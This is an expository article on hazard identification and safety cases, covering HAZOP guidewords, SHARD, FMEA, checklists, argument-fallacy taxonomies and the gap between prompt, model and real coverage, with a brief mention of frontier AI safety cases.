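# Guidewords, Checklists and Defeater Categories in the Search for Hazards and Doubts

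## Hazards, safety cases and what a complete search would be

In hazard identification, safety engineers try to work out how a system could hurt someone before anything goes wrong. A hazard is a system state or event that can lead to harm, such as a tank under too much pressure, a drug pump delivering a double dose, or an autopilot pitching an aircraft's nose down without a pilot's command. Engineers can't find every hazard just by looking at a design, so they use prompts. Some prompts are single words such as "more" or "reverse", which a team applies to each part of a design in a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). Others are lists of the ways components fail, or checklists based on earlier accidents. People who write and review safety arguments use categories of doubt for much the same purpose. Engineers disagree about how complete a search with such prompts can be, partly because "complete"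 can mean at least three things.

### What hazard identification produces

Definitions of a hazard vary a little. NOPSEMA's *Hazard identification* (2025), a guidance note from Australia's offshore petroleum safety regulator, defines it as a situation with the potential to harm human health or safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) distinguishes the hazard, a potential source of harm, from the hazardous event that can cause the harm. In its broad sense, the word covers both the source and the event. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and nobody can estimate it for a hazard that has not been identified.

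Hazard identification is usually a structured group discussion. People who know the facility, including those who operate it, go through it section by section with drawings, procedures and records of past incidents, and ask what could go wrong. NOPSEMA wants the record of this discussion to link each hazard to its underlying causes, the events it could lead to and the measures that control it, and to preserve the assumptions, disputed points and gaps in knowledge. An entry that just says "corrosion" is too vague, because whoever later chooses the controls needs to know where the corrosion can occur, under what circumstances and how fast.

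*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) sets out the traditional sequence for developing a critical system such as aircraft flight control. Engineers describe the environment and what the system must do in it, then analyse the hazards. The later steps all depend on this analysis. Engineers derive safety requirements from the hazards. These are constraints on what the system may do and how often it may fail. Requirements validation checks that the requirements eliminate or reduce every hazard. Engineers then specify and build the system, and verification checks that it meets the requirements. Finally, they make an overall argument that all of this was enough.

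If the team never thinks of the uncommanded pitch-down, no one writes a requirement about it. Validation compares the requirements with the known hazards, and verification compares the system with the requirements, so neither reveals the omission. Everyone can do the later steps properly and find no problem, because none of those steps looks for hazards that the first search missed. Engineers do sometimes come across a new hazard while working out the design, but this depends on somebody noticing it. For example, a fire suppression system added to deal with a fire in the electronics bay can itself fail in dangerous ways, and the team then has to repeat the analysis.

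Bloomfield and Rushby cite civil aviation's record as evidence that the early steps are the weak ones. They write that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification, even though the industry uses fairly elementary methods, mainly code review, static analysis and testing. They trace all the failures to requirements validation, and the underlying problem may lie in hazard analysis and the other early steps. Their example is the pair of fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving MCAS, an automatic function that pushed the nose down. Nobody had dealt properly with the likelihood and the hazards of a fault in a single sensor. The claim is sweeping, and it groups hazards that nobody imagined with hazards that somebody imagined but judged too lightly. Both kinds get past verification in the same way, but only the first is a failure of search.

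People can also drop a hazard from the analysis after finding it. NOPSEMA warns operators against excluding a hazard because existing controls make it look unlikely. Controls deteriorate, and people may neglect a control if they no longer know what it is for.

Australian law requires the operator of an offshore facility to identify *all* hazards that could cause a major accident, meaning an event that could kill several people. NOPSEMA says that a simple structured brainstorm will find the majority of hazards at many facilities, and that an operator may need several techniques to find the rest. The checks it suggests for completeness mostly concern how the search was done, including who took part, which methods they used, how accurate the drawings were and how much time they had. These checks are sensible, but a search can pass all of them and still miss a hazard.

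### The premise that a safety case leaves out

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues, and it has since spread to railways, aviation, medicine, oil and gas, and defence. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) links the practice's growth to a series of disasters, including the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988.

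*Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012) contains the smallest useful example. The top claim is that the system is safe. Two lower claims support it, one that hazard A is gone and the other that hazard B is gone. Two pieces of evidence support the claim about A, and one supports the claim about B. A reader can inspect each piece of evidence, find it sound, and accept both lower claims.

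The top claim, that the system is safe, still doesn't follow from A and B being gone. The argument relies on an unstated rule, which Goodenough and colleagues supply, that a system is safe if all hazards have gone. Since the evidence covers only A and B, the argument also needs the premise that there are no other hazards. If *L* is the list of hazards the evidence covers and *H* is the set of actual hazards, the argument works only if *H* ⊆ *L*, which nothing in the case supports.

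Adding the word "identified" to the premise doesn't help. In *Dotting the Is and Crossing the Ts*, Cassano and Maibaum use an argument of this kind (all identified hazards have been dealt with, therefore the system is safe) to test when a safety argument is properly formulated. An engineer can show that this premise is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. The conclusion would follow if the premise covered all hazards, but an engineer can't show that.

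Hawkins gives the example of an insulin pump whose hazard log, the running record of known hazards, has three entries: blood sugar too low, blood sugar too high, and infection. The safety case argues that each risk is under control. Hawkins then challenges the case on the ground that the log may be incomplete, and cites a report that patients using earlier pumps had allergic reactions to the materials. The case contained no mistake about blood sugar or infection, but it omitted allergy because the log did. In Hawkins's example the developers add a fourth entry, but that fixes only the one omission. To address the general doubt about completeness, Hawkins prescribes a separate argument about how people compiled the log, plus a system for reporting new hazards once the pump is in use, since the log may never be complete.

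The pump is a teaching example, but the Nimrod, a British military plane lost over Afghanistan in 2006, had a real safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, wrote of the safety case, as Hawkins quotes, "It missed the key dangers." He also concluded that a properly prepared case would have saved the aircraft. The Nimrod shows that a finished safety case can omit what matters most. It is poor evidence about what a careful search would miss, because the review found errors throughout and carelessness explains much of the failure.

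A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, its evidence, or the step from evidence to claim. One example is "There may be a hazard C that nobody listed." It casts doubt on the step, so it is an undercutting defeater, one of three types that writers on safety cases commonly distinguish.

The search for hazards and the search for doubts are closely related, because an unlisted hazard is a doubt about the safety case. A reviewer who tries to list every doubt about the case faces the same problem one level up, since that list may be incomplete too. Goodenough and colleagues draw this parallel, saying that hazard analysis is unlikely to find every hazard and that nobody will ever find every defeater, if only because a system's surroundings change and people use it in ways no one foresaw. *Eliminative Induction*, by Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, gives the hidden premise its own box in the diagram.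 Its example lists three possible design errors in a medical device's keypad (two keys pressed at once, ambiguous markings, one press that registers twice) and adds the doubt that the list leaves out some relevant error. This shows a reviewer that the list may be incomplete, but it does not identify what is missing.

Some lists can be shown to be complete. In another example from the 2012 report, the claim is that a small program contains no error of a kind that shows up every time the faulty code runs. The argument covers each of the program's four "basic blocks", stretches of instructions with one way in and one way out, and the corresponding doubt is that someone has missed a block. This doubt has the same form as the one about hazards A and B, but the program is a finite text, so an analyst can go through it and list its blocks. There is no comparable text from which to list the hazards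 of an insulin pump in a hospital. Much of the argument over prompts is about how close a method can bring a hazard search to the completeness possible for the program's blocks.

The same questions now arise for artificial intelligence, where developers have begun to write safety cases for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, and outsiders have begun to criticise those cases. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) treats safety cases as a viable basis for deciding whether to deploy a model, but warns that time pressure and AI-written documents can produce a case that no decision-maker really understands. For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six reviewers spent about a day a week for three months on a case that Google DeepMind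 had published for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. They worked out their own routes from the model to severe harm, partly to test whether the company's account of those routes was complete. Some documents now also state the hidden premise openly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists "Threat modeling is sufficient" as a separate claim, where a threat model is an account of how harm could come about. Feakins and colleagues likewise include a place in their sample safety case for confidence that the list of hazardous events is complete, but they find it unclear at present which events such a list should contain for a frontier model.

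### Three kinds of coverage

A team that reports a complete search may have any of three things in mind.

*Prompt coverage* is the share of the listed prompts that the team has considered. *Model coverage* is the share of possible problems that the prompts reach, counting only problems described by the team's chosen model of the system or argument. *Real coverage* is the share of actual problems that the search has found.

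An invented case shows how much they can differ. A team reviews a hot-water tank. Its model of the tank has three quantities (water inflow, temperature and water level), and each can be too high, too low or change suddenly, which makes nine possible problems. The team applies the prompts "more" and "less" to each quantity and discusses all six resulting questions. Suppose the tank actually has eight hazards.

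| Hazard the tank actually has | In the team's model? | Reached by a prompt? | Found? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water hot enough to scald | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Overflow onto electrical wiring | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Low water leaves the heater exposed, and it catches fire | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bacteria grow in lukewarm water | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sudden temperature change cracks the tank | Yes | No | No |
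| Cleaning chemical left in the tank | No | No | No |
| Wall bracket gives way | No | No | No |
| Fault elsewhere in the building makes the pipes live | No | No | No |

Prompt coverage is six out of six. Model coverage is six out of nine, because neither prompt raises sudden change. Real coverage is three out of eight.

The team missed the five hazards for different reasons. It missed the cracked tank because the prompt list was incomplete, and a third prompt, "sudden", would probably have led the team to it. It missed the bacteria because it lacked knowledge. The team asked about low temperature but thought only of unpleasant showers. The last three hazards lie outside the model, so no prompt applied to flow, temperature or level leads to them. Adding "sudden" would bring model coverage to nine out of nine, but real coverage would still be at most four out of eight.

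The same applies to doubts about an argument. Goodenough and colleagues measure confidence in a claim by counting how many of the identified doubts have been eliminated, and they call a full score "total" confidence. They note that the number of identified doubts can always grow. A score of four out of four therefore means that every doubt on the list has been eliminated, but the list may be incomplete.

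Prompt coverage is easy to measure, and review meeting minutes record it. Model coverage takes more thought, but anyone who has the model can in principle work it out. Real coverage is what matters to the people standing next to the tank, but outside an invented example nobody knows the denominator. Researchers can only estimate real coverage, for instance by comparing what different teams find in the same system or by checking a finished analysis against later accidents.

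There are four competing views on how well prompts can help reviewers find hazards and doubts. Supporters of a full grid hold that applying a small set of guidewords to every part of a design can lead reviewers to consider every kind of departure from the design intent, which is what each part is supposed to do. Supporters of lists drawn from experience hold that the most useful prompts are records of past failures in machines and arguments. A third group holds that reviewers can search an argument thoroughly by sorting possible doubts into those that attack the claim, the evidence or the step between them. Sceptics hold that no fixed list is enough, however well designed and carefully used.

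## The case for a full grid of prompts: HAZOP guidewords

A HAZOP team begins with the design intent of each part, not with a list of known hazards. Supporters of a full grid think a small set of guidewords is enough because an intention can fail in only a limited number of ways. This argument is quite strong for pipes and tanks, but it relies on several things that the guidewords can't provide.

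### How HAZOP began

Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), a British chemical company, developed HAZOP in the 1960s. It had compared how different parts of the company reviewed plant designs and concluded that the quality of a review depended too heavily on who took part. According to the UK Ministry of Defence guidance *HAZOP* (ASEMS Online), ICI then asked its method study experts to devise a formal technique and hand it over to the engineers. In the lecture slides *HAZOP*, Rausand (2005) dates the start of this work to 1963 and traces it to earlier "critical examination" techniques.

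Chemical companies widely adopted HAZOP after an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people in 1974. Petroleum companies followed. Food and water companies later adopted HAZOP, mostly to look for contamination.

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published a standard for the method, IEC 61882, in 2001. Britain adopted it word for word as BSI's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2001). The current edition is IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016).

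### Working through a design

The 2001 edition recommends a team of at least four people and rarely more than seven. The leader should have no close ties to the design team. A designer explains how the system works, a user representative explains how people will operate it, and a recorder writes down the findings.

The team first divides the design into nodes, which are pieces small enough to discuss on their own, such as a pipe, a vessel or one step in a procedure. For each node the team states the design intent, then picks a parameter, a property that matters there, such as flow or pressure. It applies a guideword to the parameter to produce a deviation. If the deviation is credible, the team looks for its causes, its consequences and the existing safeguards, and recommends a change if the safeguards are too weak. The team repeats this for every guideword, parameter and node.

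ASEMS Online works through the refuelling of a ship at sea. The node runs from a tanker's pump, along a hose, to the receiving ship's fuel tank. The intent is to move fuel in that direction at 500 litres a minute. Applying "reverse" to "flow" gives "reverse flow", and somebody has to think of a way for fuel to run backwards. One way is siphoning when the crew disconnect the hose. Fuel could then spill onto the ship or into the sea and catch fire, or splash the person holding the hose. Under the existing safeguards, the operator closes a valve before disconnecting the hose and wears gloves and goggles. The example ends with a recommendation to fit a non-return valve.

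The guideword supplied only the idea of fuel flowing the wrong way, and someone who knew about hoses had to think of the siphon. BSI describes the whole examination as a creative process in which the deviations serve as "triggering devices" for the team's imagination.

HAZOP has seven basic guidewords. The meanings below follow BSI, except that they use the sharper distinction between "no" and "other than" from *Understanding HAZOP Deviations*, a note by the American process-safety consultancy Primatech.

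| Guideword | What happens to the intention | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No | None of it happens, and nothing else does | No liquid flows |
| More | A quantity is higher than intended | The liquid is too hot |
| Less | A quantity is lower than intended | The pressure is too low |
| As well as | All of it happens, and so does something else | Water travels along with the oil |
| Part of | Only some of it happens | One ingredient of a mixture is missing |
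| Reverse | The opposite happens | Liquid flows backwards |
| Other than | None of it happens, and something else does | The wrong liquid arrives |

BSI adds four more words for time and order: early, late, before and after.

A team can either record only the problems it finds or record every combination of guideword and parameter, including the harmless ones. BSI calls the second style cumbersome but says it provides evidence that the study was thorough. However, a full worksheet shows only that the team covered the prompts.

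### A feed line with 35 cells

Pumfrey's doctoral thesis, *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses* (1999), adapts an example from Trevor Kletz, the ICI engineer who wrote the first main textbook on HAZOP. A pump moves liquid hydrocarbon from storage to a settling tank, and the liquid then goes to a reactor. If the team treats the line and the settling tank as one node and picks five parameters, seven guidewords give a grid of 35 cells.

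| | Flow | Pressure | Temperature | Composition | Level in tank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Reactor gets no feed | Line loses all pressure | – | – | Tank is empty |
| More | Tank overfills | Line takes full pump pressure | Hot feed raises the pressure | Too much of one component | Tank overfills |
| Less | Reactor gets too little feed | Pressure too low to move the liquid | Feed too cold | Too little of one component | Tank runs low |
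| As well as | A reaction starts in the pipe | – | – | Water or air in the feed | – |
| Part of | Transfer stops halfway | – | – | A component is missing | – |
| Reverse | Liquid runs back to storage | Suction in the line | – | – | – |
| Other than | Line is open for maintenance | – | – | Wrong liquid in the line | – |

Pumfrey's extract from Kletz covers four of these cells, and the other entries are illustrative. In the extract, "no flow" happens if storage has no hydrocarbon to send or the pump fails. Either way the reactor loses its feed and polymer forms in a heat exchanger, so the team asks for a low-level alarm on the settling tank. "More flow" happens if the level control valve fails open or somebody bypasses it by mistake. The team asks for a high-level alarm, a check on the size of the overflow and a procedure for locking the bypass. "More pressure" happens if a valve is closed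 while the pump is running. "More temperature" comes from hot liquid in storage, which raises the pressure further down the line.

A good engineer might have thought of all of this without a grid, but with one the team has to consider all four deviations, including any that nobody was worried about.

Fourteen of the 35 cells are empty. "No temperature" is meaningless because every liquid has a temperature, and a level can't run in reverse. BSI expects such gaps, because some combinations don't produce a credible deviation. It also expects overlaps, such as the overfilled tank that appears under both "more flow" and "more level".

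Deciding that a cell is empty takes judgement, though. Primatech suggests reading "as well as flow" as a question about what else can happen while the liquid flows. The liquid might start to polymerise and block the pipe, or it might foam. But the phrase sounds like nonsense, so a tired team could easily put a dash in that cell and move on.

### Why the grid might be exhaustive

Some guidance makes very large claims for the guidewords. ASEMS Online says they "ensure complete coverage of all possible problems". Primatech is a little more careful, claiming only that any conceivable deviation from the design intent can be generated by applying one of the standard guidewords to a parameter. There is a decent argument for this narrower claim.

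Take a measured quantity with an intended value *x*₀ greater than zero, and let *x* be the actual value. If *x* differs from *x*₀, then exactly one of four things is true:

- *x* is greater than *x*₀, which is "more";
- *x* lies between zero and *x*₀, which is "less";
- *x* is zero, which is "no";
- *x* is below zero, which is "reverse".

The four words cover every possibility, and seeing this requires no knowledge of chemistry or past accidents. The same reasoning works if the designers intended a range, with the top and bottom of the range in place of *x*₀.

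A similar argument works for the things that matter but aren't numbers. Let *I* be the set of things the designers want to happen at a node, and *A* the set of things that do happen. Suppose the two sets differ. If *A* is empty, the word is "no". If *A* isn't empty but shares nothing with *I*, the word is "other than". If *A* includes some but not all of *I*, the word is "part of", whether or not something extra also happens. The only case left is that *A* includes all of *I* plus something more, and the word for that is "as well as".

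Adding a parameter can catch some deviations that the guidewords seem to miss. In the hot-water tank described earlier, the prompts "more" and "less" missed the sudden temperature change that cracked the tank, because the temperature could stay within its limits and still change too fast. The rate of change is itself a quantity, so if the team adds it as a parameter, "more" leads them to the sudden change that cracked the tank.

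This is an advantage over a list of known failures, which carries no such guarantee. It resembles the small program with four basic blocks, where an analyst could show that the list was complete. But the defender's reply shifts the difficulty, because somebody has to think of adding the rate of change.

### What the argument takes for granted

BSI says that for a search to be comprehensive, the guidewords must cover all deviations and the parameters (which BSI calls "elements" and "characteristics") must cover all relevant aspects of the design intent. The argument above addresses only the guidewords, and BSI concedes that the choice of elements is to some extent subjective.

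BSI notes that most written statements of intent cover only basic functions under normal operating conditions. They rarely mention severe vibration, voltage surges or water hammer (the shock that runs through a pipe when the flow stops abruptly), and they don't specifically mention corrosion or ageing. BSI tells the team to consider these things anyway, but a team that takes its parameters from these statements will have no column for them in its grid.

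One response is to use a very long list of parameters. Rausand's slides give 26 examples, from flow and viscosity to maintenance and communication. With seven guidewords, that makes 182 cells for a single node. Rausand also wants the team to consider seven modes of operation, including start-up and emergency shutdown, which brings the total to 1,274. At one minute per cell, the team would need about 21 hours for one node, or eleven meetings at Rausand's two-hour maximum. Many of the cells would be empty. In practice, the leader decides before the meeting which combinations seem to apply, and the 2016 edition of the standard endorses this as a way to save time. The selection is sensible, but it means that what the team discusses again depends on one person's judgement.

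The search also depends on how the team divides the process into nodes. A flood or a power cut can affect every node at once, but a team that works pipe by pipe may never discuss it. Primatech recommends adding "global nodes" that represent the whole process, which helps only if the team remembers to add them. Hazards that require two deviations at once are even harder to find, because the team considers deviations one at a time.

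The statement of intent can also be wrong. Guidewords find departures from the intent, so they can't find a hazard in the intended behaviour itself. The allergy missing from Hawkins's insulin pump log is an example. A pump made of the specified plastic can deliver the right dose at the right time and still cause an allergic reaction. The team could fill in every cell correctly and find no deviation. BSI places verification of the design intent outside the HAZOP study. It does ask the leader to make sure that the intent is correct and complete before the study proceeds, but it provides no guidewords for doing so.

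### What "other than" adds

The second half of the completeness argument depends on the guideword "other than", which covers every departure that the other guidewords miss, such as a line carrying the wrong liquid. Pumfrey calls it a "catch-all" that teams must interpret carefully if it is to reveal situations the other words have not prompted.

The guideword "other than" covers whatever the other guidewords miss, but it gives no hint of what that might be. "Reverse flow" makes people picture liquid running backwards, and an experienced engineer can soon name a cause. Under "more temperature", Rausand can list failed cooling water, a fire, faulty controls and several other causes. "Other than flow" is like adding "or some hazard that nobody listed" to a list of hazards.

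A team can raise its model coverage to 100% by adding "other than" to its guidewords, but its real coverage will not change unless someone in the room thinks of something.

Engineers get round this by giving "other than" a conventional meaning. In Pumfrey's table, it means any state other than normal operation, such as start-up, shutdown or maintenance. BSI's example is the transfer of the wrong material. These prompts will probably help a team find hazards it would otherwise miss, but they come from experience of running chemical plants. The grid would still be logically exhaustive if "other than" suggested nothing to the team.

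### New words for software

By the early 1990s engineers wanted to use HAZOP on computer systems, where the flows consist of messages. Some of the original guidewords did not fit well. In BSI's table of guideword interpretations for programmable systems, "more" means that data arrives at a higher rate than intended, and "reverse" is normally not relevant. Pumfrey notes that chemical engineers had spent about thirty years refining their guidewords, and that it was uncertain whether the same set would work for software at all.

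Pumfrey's answer was a variant called SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design), developed at the University of York through trials with British Aerospace. It starts from existing classifications of computer failures, which treat each message as a service that delivers a piece of information with a particular value at a particular time. The final version has five guidewords. "Omission" means the message never arrives, and "commission" means one arrives when none was due. "Early" and "late" refer to timing. "Value" means the message contains the wrong information.

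For a single message, these five are exhaustive in much the same way as the HAZOP words. A message that is due either arrives or doesn't. If it arrives, its timing and its value can each be right or wrong. The only other possibility is a message that arrives when none is due.

Pumfrey's first list was longer. It had six classes of failure, because it split wrong values into those that the receiver could detect and those that it couldn't. A table then turned each class into more precise words for each type of data and method of communication. For a true-or-false signal, for instance, the table replaced "wrong value" with "stuck at 0" and "stuck at 1". A five-person team tried this approach on part of an aircraft's electronics and found that the table hindered them more than it helped. They argued over the entries, kept revising them, and then had to go back over finished pages to see whether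 the new words suggested anything new. Afterwards they said they would rather have worked with the six general words. They also thought the traditional HAZOP words were less relevant to software.

A later study of a computer-assisted braking system reduced the six words to five. The two analysts realised that a missing or late message can also be detectable or undetectable, so they moved detectability to a separate column of the worksheet.

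These trials suggest that logical completeness and usefulness as a prompt are different properties. The detailed table was meant to guide the team more closely, but it got in the way. BSI similarly warns that a guideword that is too specific may limit ideas, while one that is too general may fail to focus the study. Redundant guidewords can also be worth having, because they can make a problem easier to think of. If messages should arrive in the order A, B, C, D but arrive as A, B, D, C, an analyst can describe the fault using only omission and commission, without "early" or "late", but Pumfrey finds it much more natural to say that C came late.

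"Value" has the same weakness as "other than". It covers every mistake in the content of a message, and Pumfrey found no further general prompts for it because wrong values depend so much on the application. An analyst worried about a drug pump's dose gets more help from the old words "more" and "less".

SHARD addresses one of HAZOP's gaps by having analysts ask whether the intended operation is safe before they apply any guidewords. Pumfrey also reminds them that the specification may be faulty. Another gap appeared during the braking study. Pumfrey had first planned to analyse only the application software, assuming that others would show that the hardware and operating system were reliable. But the braking system used three processors, and some of its safety features worked by altering the timing of tasks. Hardware and scheduling faults were too important as causes of dangerous deviations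 to omit, so the analysts recorded them and left them for other methods to investigate.

Pumfrey's thesis distinguishes the deviations that the guidewords suggest to analysts from those that are really possible, which only a "perfect observer" with complete knowledge of the system could list. The suggested set will include some impossible deviations and almost certainly omit some possible ones.

### The limits in IEC 61882

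The international standard claims much less for HAZOP than some of the method's supporters do. BSI says that guidewords maximise the chances of a complete study, but that no technique can guarantee finding every hazard. It advises against relying on HAZOP alone for a complex system.

The 2001 edition gives several reasons. A HAZOP team examines the parts of a system one at a time, but a serious hazard may involve several parts interacting. A deviation in one part may be caused by another, so a local fix can leave the cause in place. The team can deal with this by following the effects of each deviation into the next part, but BSI admits that "in practice this is frequently not done". The team also considers only what appears on the design representation, which is the drawings or other description it works from.

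Another listed limit is that a HAZOP's success depends greatly on the leader's ability and experience, and on the team's knowledge and how its members interact. This is close to the complaint that led ICI to develop HAZOP nearly forty years earlier. The method makes the questions teams ask more alike but can't do the same for their answers, and the siphon in the refuelling example shows how much depends on those answers.

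Primatech's *Comparison of First and Second Editions of HAZOP Application Guide, IEC 61882* (2017) quotes the passages that changed in 2016. The second edition replaces the remark about what teams frequently fail to do with a warning that, in a highly interlinked system, the team may not follow up every eventuality and may need a more rigorous analysis of events. It also says that activities missing from the design representation "might not always be considered", whereas the first edition said that they are not.

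The 2016 edition partly makes up for those missing activities. It lets the team add general prompts such as "access" and "maintenance", which are not strictly properties of any part, and finish with a "common sense check" against a checklist. Both additions draw on experience of what teams tend to forget. This fits the introduction to both editions, where IEC presents HAZOP as a way to enhance experience-based approaches such as codes of practice, not replace them.

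## The case for lists drawn from experience: FMEA, checklists and catalogues of argument flaws

Anyone who had read the reports about earlier insulin pumps could easily have added the allergic reactions missing from the pump's hazard log, but no guideword could have led a team to them. Supporters of lists drawn from experience think many hazards are like this. Machines often fail in the same ways as similar earlier machines, so a record of past failures is the best guide to what to look for next. Some researchers have extended this idea to safety cases by collecting the mistakes and doubts found in earlier ones.

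### Failure mode and effects analysis

In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an engineer lists the ways each component of a system can fail and traces what each failure would do. The Reliability Analysis Center's *Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1993), a guide from a US military information centre, credits NASA with developing the method to make space hardware more reliable. The US military had its own standard for ships by 1974, and the Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) then extended the method to all the department's systems and equipment except software. In 1993 the Reliability Analysis Center reported that the vast majority of FMEAs followed the 1980 procedures, which the department withdrew in 1998.

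The analyst starts by defining the system, including what each part does, the conditions it works in and what counts as a failure. Block diagrams show how the parts depend on each other. The analyst then fills in a worksheet with a row for each failure mode, which is the way a failure shows itself. A valve that stays shut is a failure mode, and the burnt-out coil that keeps it shut is a cause. The row also gives the effects on the component, the next level up and the whole system.

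The analyst assigns each failure mode a severity category based on the worst that could happen. Category I failures may kill someone or destroy the system, and Category II failures may cause severe injury or major damage. Category III covers minor injury or damage, and Category IV covers failures that only require an unscheduled repair. Finally, the analyst records how the operators would notice the failure, what they could do about it and how a design change could remove or control the risk.

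The Department of Defense wants the analyst to check every item against a short list of typical failure conditions:

- it operates too early;
- it fails to operate when it should;
- it operates intermittently;
- it fails to stop when it should;
- it loses its output or fails during operation;
- its output is degraded.

Suppose a gas burner heats the hot-water tank described earlier, and one valve controls the gas. The rows below cover four of these conditions. The entries are illustrative, and the table leaves out the middle level of effect.

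| Failure mode | Possible cause | Local effect | System effect | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens before the burner can light | Faulty control signal | Unburnt gas flows | Gas collects and explodes | I |
| Doesn't open when the water is cold | Burnt-out coil | No gas flows | No hot water | IV |
| Doesn't close when the water is hot | Grit under the seal | Gas keeps flowing | Water hot enough to scald severely | II |
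| Opens only partway | Worn spring | Too little gas flows | Lukewarm water | IV |

The last row contains a mistake. Bacteria can grow in lukewarm water, so this failure could make someone seriously ill. An analyst who doesn't know that will give it the lowest severity. The HAZOP team missed the same hazard for the same reason.

The list of conditions looks a lot like a set of guidewords, and its seventh entry, "other unique failure conditions", works like the guideword "other than". The other source of failure modes is reliability data, which draws on experience. The Department of Defense prefers results from tests on the actual equipment under the actual conditions of use. If there are none, the analyst can use handbooks or records of similar items.

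The Reliability Analysis Center gives the example of a common type of transistor. In 57% of recorded failures it leaked too much current between two of its terminals. In 34% it broke down at too low a voltage, and in 9% the circuit through it went open. If the transistor fails 0.12345 times per million hours, multiplying by 57% gives about 0.07 leakage failures per million hours. An analyst can go on to rank the failure modes with the formula

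*C* = *β* × *α* × *λ* × *t*

where *λ* is the part's failure rate, *α* is the share of failures that take this form, *t* is the time in use, and *β* is the probability that such a failure leads to the loss of the mission. This ranking is the "criticality" in the standard's title.

The three shares add up to 100% because they are shares of the failures that people observed. They would still add up to 100% if the transistor could fail in a fourth way that nobody had recorded, so the total doesn't show that the list of modes is complete.

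### Which way to search

Gleirscher and Carlan (2017), in *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases*, describe FMEA as inductive, meaning the analyst reasons from causes to effects. In a fault tree analysis, the analyst starts with an accident and works back to the combinations of events that could produce it. They apply both methods to train doors. Their FMEA starts with faults such as a controller calculating the wrong door position. Their fault tree starts with a train leaving with its doors open, and one branch leads back to a broken position sensor combined with faulty infrared sensors.

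A HAZOP team starts from a deviation such as "more flow", which can result from a broken part and lead to an accident. In Kletz's feed line, the team traced the deviation back to a faulty level control valve and forward to an overfilled tank. An FMEA would connect the same two events but start from the valve.

Each method's starting point affects what it is likely to miss. The HAZOP of the feed line also found that somebody might open the valve's bypass by mistake. No component has failed in that case, so an analyst looking for failed parts could easily miss it. A HAZOP team listing the causes of "more flow" might forget one of the valves, but an FMEA analyst works from a parts list, so every valve gets at least one row. Because the list is finite, an engineer can check that every part on it has been analysed, but has no similar way to check that each part has all the rows it needs.

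The contrast is less sharp early in a project, before the designers have chosen the hardware. At that stage the analyst can do a functional FMEA, which lists what each part of the system is supposed to deliver and how that output could fail. This is fairly close to HAZOP, since both start from an intended function.

An FMEA analyst also treats each failure as the only one in the system, though the Department of Defense makes exceptions. If nobody would notice the first failure, the analyst has to consider a second one as well. When a back-up or safety device fails, the analyst also has to assume the failure that made the device necessary. These exceptions are sensible, but they leave many combinations of failures unexamined.

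Engineers can work in more than one direction. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Hazard identification* guide (2024) suggests FMEA when it is critical to know how equipment fails, as with control equipment, and HAZOP when a piping and instrumentation diagram shows the facility well.

### Turning accidents into checklists

A checklist is the simplest way to turn an accident into a prompt. Investigators find the cause, somebody rewrites it as a question, and later reviewers have to answer it. The Boeing 737 crashes suggest the question "What happens if this one sensor is wrong?" The reports of allergic reactions suggest "Could a patient react to the materials in this device?" A reviewer can answer both without much imagination or any knowledge of the original accidents.

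WorkSafe Western Australia includes past incidents among its common techniques for finding hazards, and it wants operators to look at incidents elsewhere as well as their own. It tells them to treat the record of hazards as a "live document" and update it from new alerts and incidents. It also lists questions to ask about each section of a facility. Some are as general as a guideword, such as which activities take place there and how they could go wrong. Others, such as whether a new control measure could itself create a hazard, sound more like lessons from past failures, as does WorkSafe's warning that workers may bypass a safety system during start-up.

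A checklist's main strength is that it stops people from forgetting known problems. Engineers retire or change jobs, and the person who remembers an accident may not be at the next design review. A checklist also wastes less time on impossible combinations than a HAZOP grid, because each question drawn from an accident concerns something that has happened. And it can include hazards outside the design intent, like the allergy.

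However, a checklist usually comes with no model of the system, so a team that finishes one knows only that it has covered every prompt. A HAZOP team can at least check its model for deviations that the guidewords miss.

Old records can also mislead. WorkSafe Western Australia warns that earlier hazard studies may be helpful but that teams shouldn't assume they are correct. If an old study doesn't mention a hazard, the earlier team may have wrongly screened it out, or the facility may have changed since. A team that builds its list from such studies will copy their omissions along with their findings. WorkSafe advises teams to take a fresh view of what they already know and to choose a technique that encourages lateral thinking about hazards nobody has identified before. That is good advice, but it relies on the same fresh thinking that the list was meant to make less necessary.

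### A catalogue of bad arguments

Safety arguments also go wrong in familiar ways. Greenwell, Holloway and Knight (2005) catalogued these mistakes in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* after reviewing three industrial safety cases. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006) published a revised version under the same title.

The three cases concerned a plan to let aircraft over Europe fly with less vertical distance between them, a proposed store for radioactive waste in Swiss clay, and a preliminary argument for the safety of Europe's whole airspace. Two reviewers read the cases independently and then agreed on which of their objections identified real fallacies. They counted 29 in the first case, two in the second and 14 in the third.

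They sorted these under three headings from T. Edward Damer's general guide to faulty reasoning. In a *relevance* fallacy, the premises have no bearing on the claim. The case for flying closer together offered four premises to show that the training of flight crews was well designed. Only one was about how well the training was designed, and the other three stated only that various parts of it had been specified.

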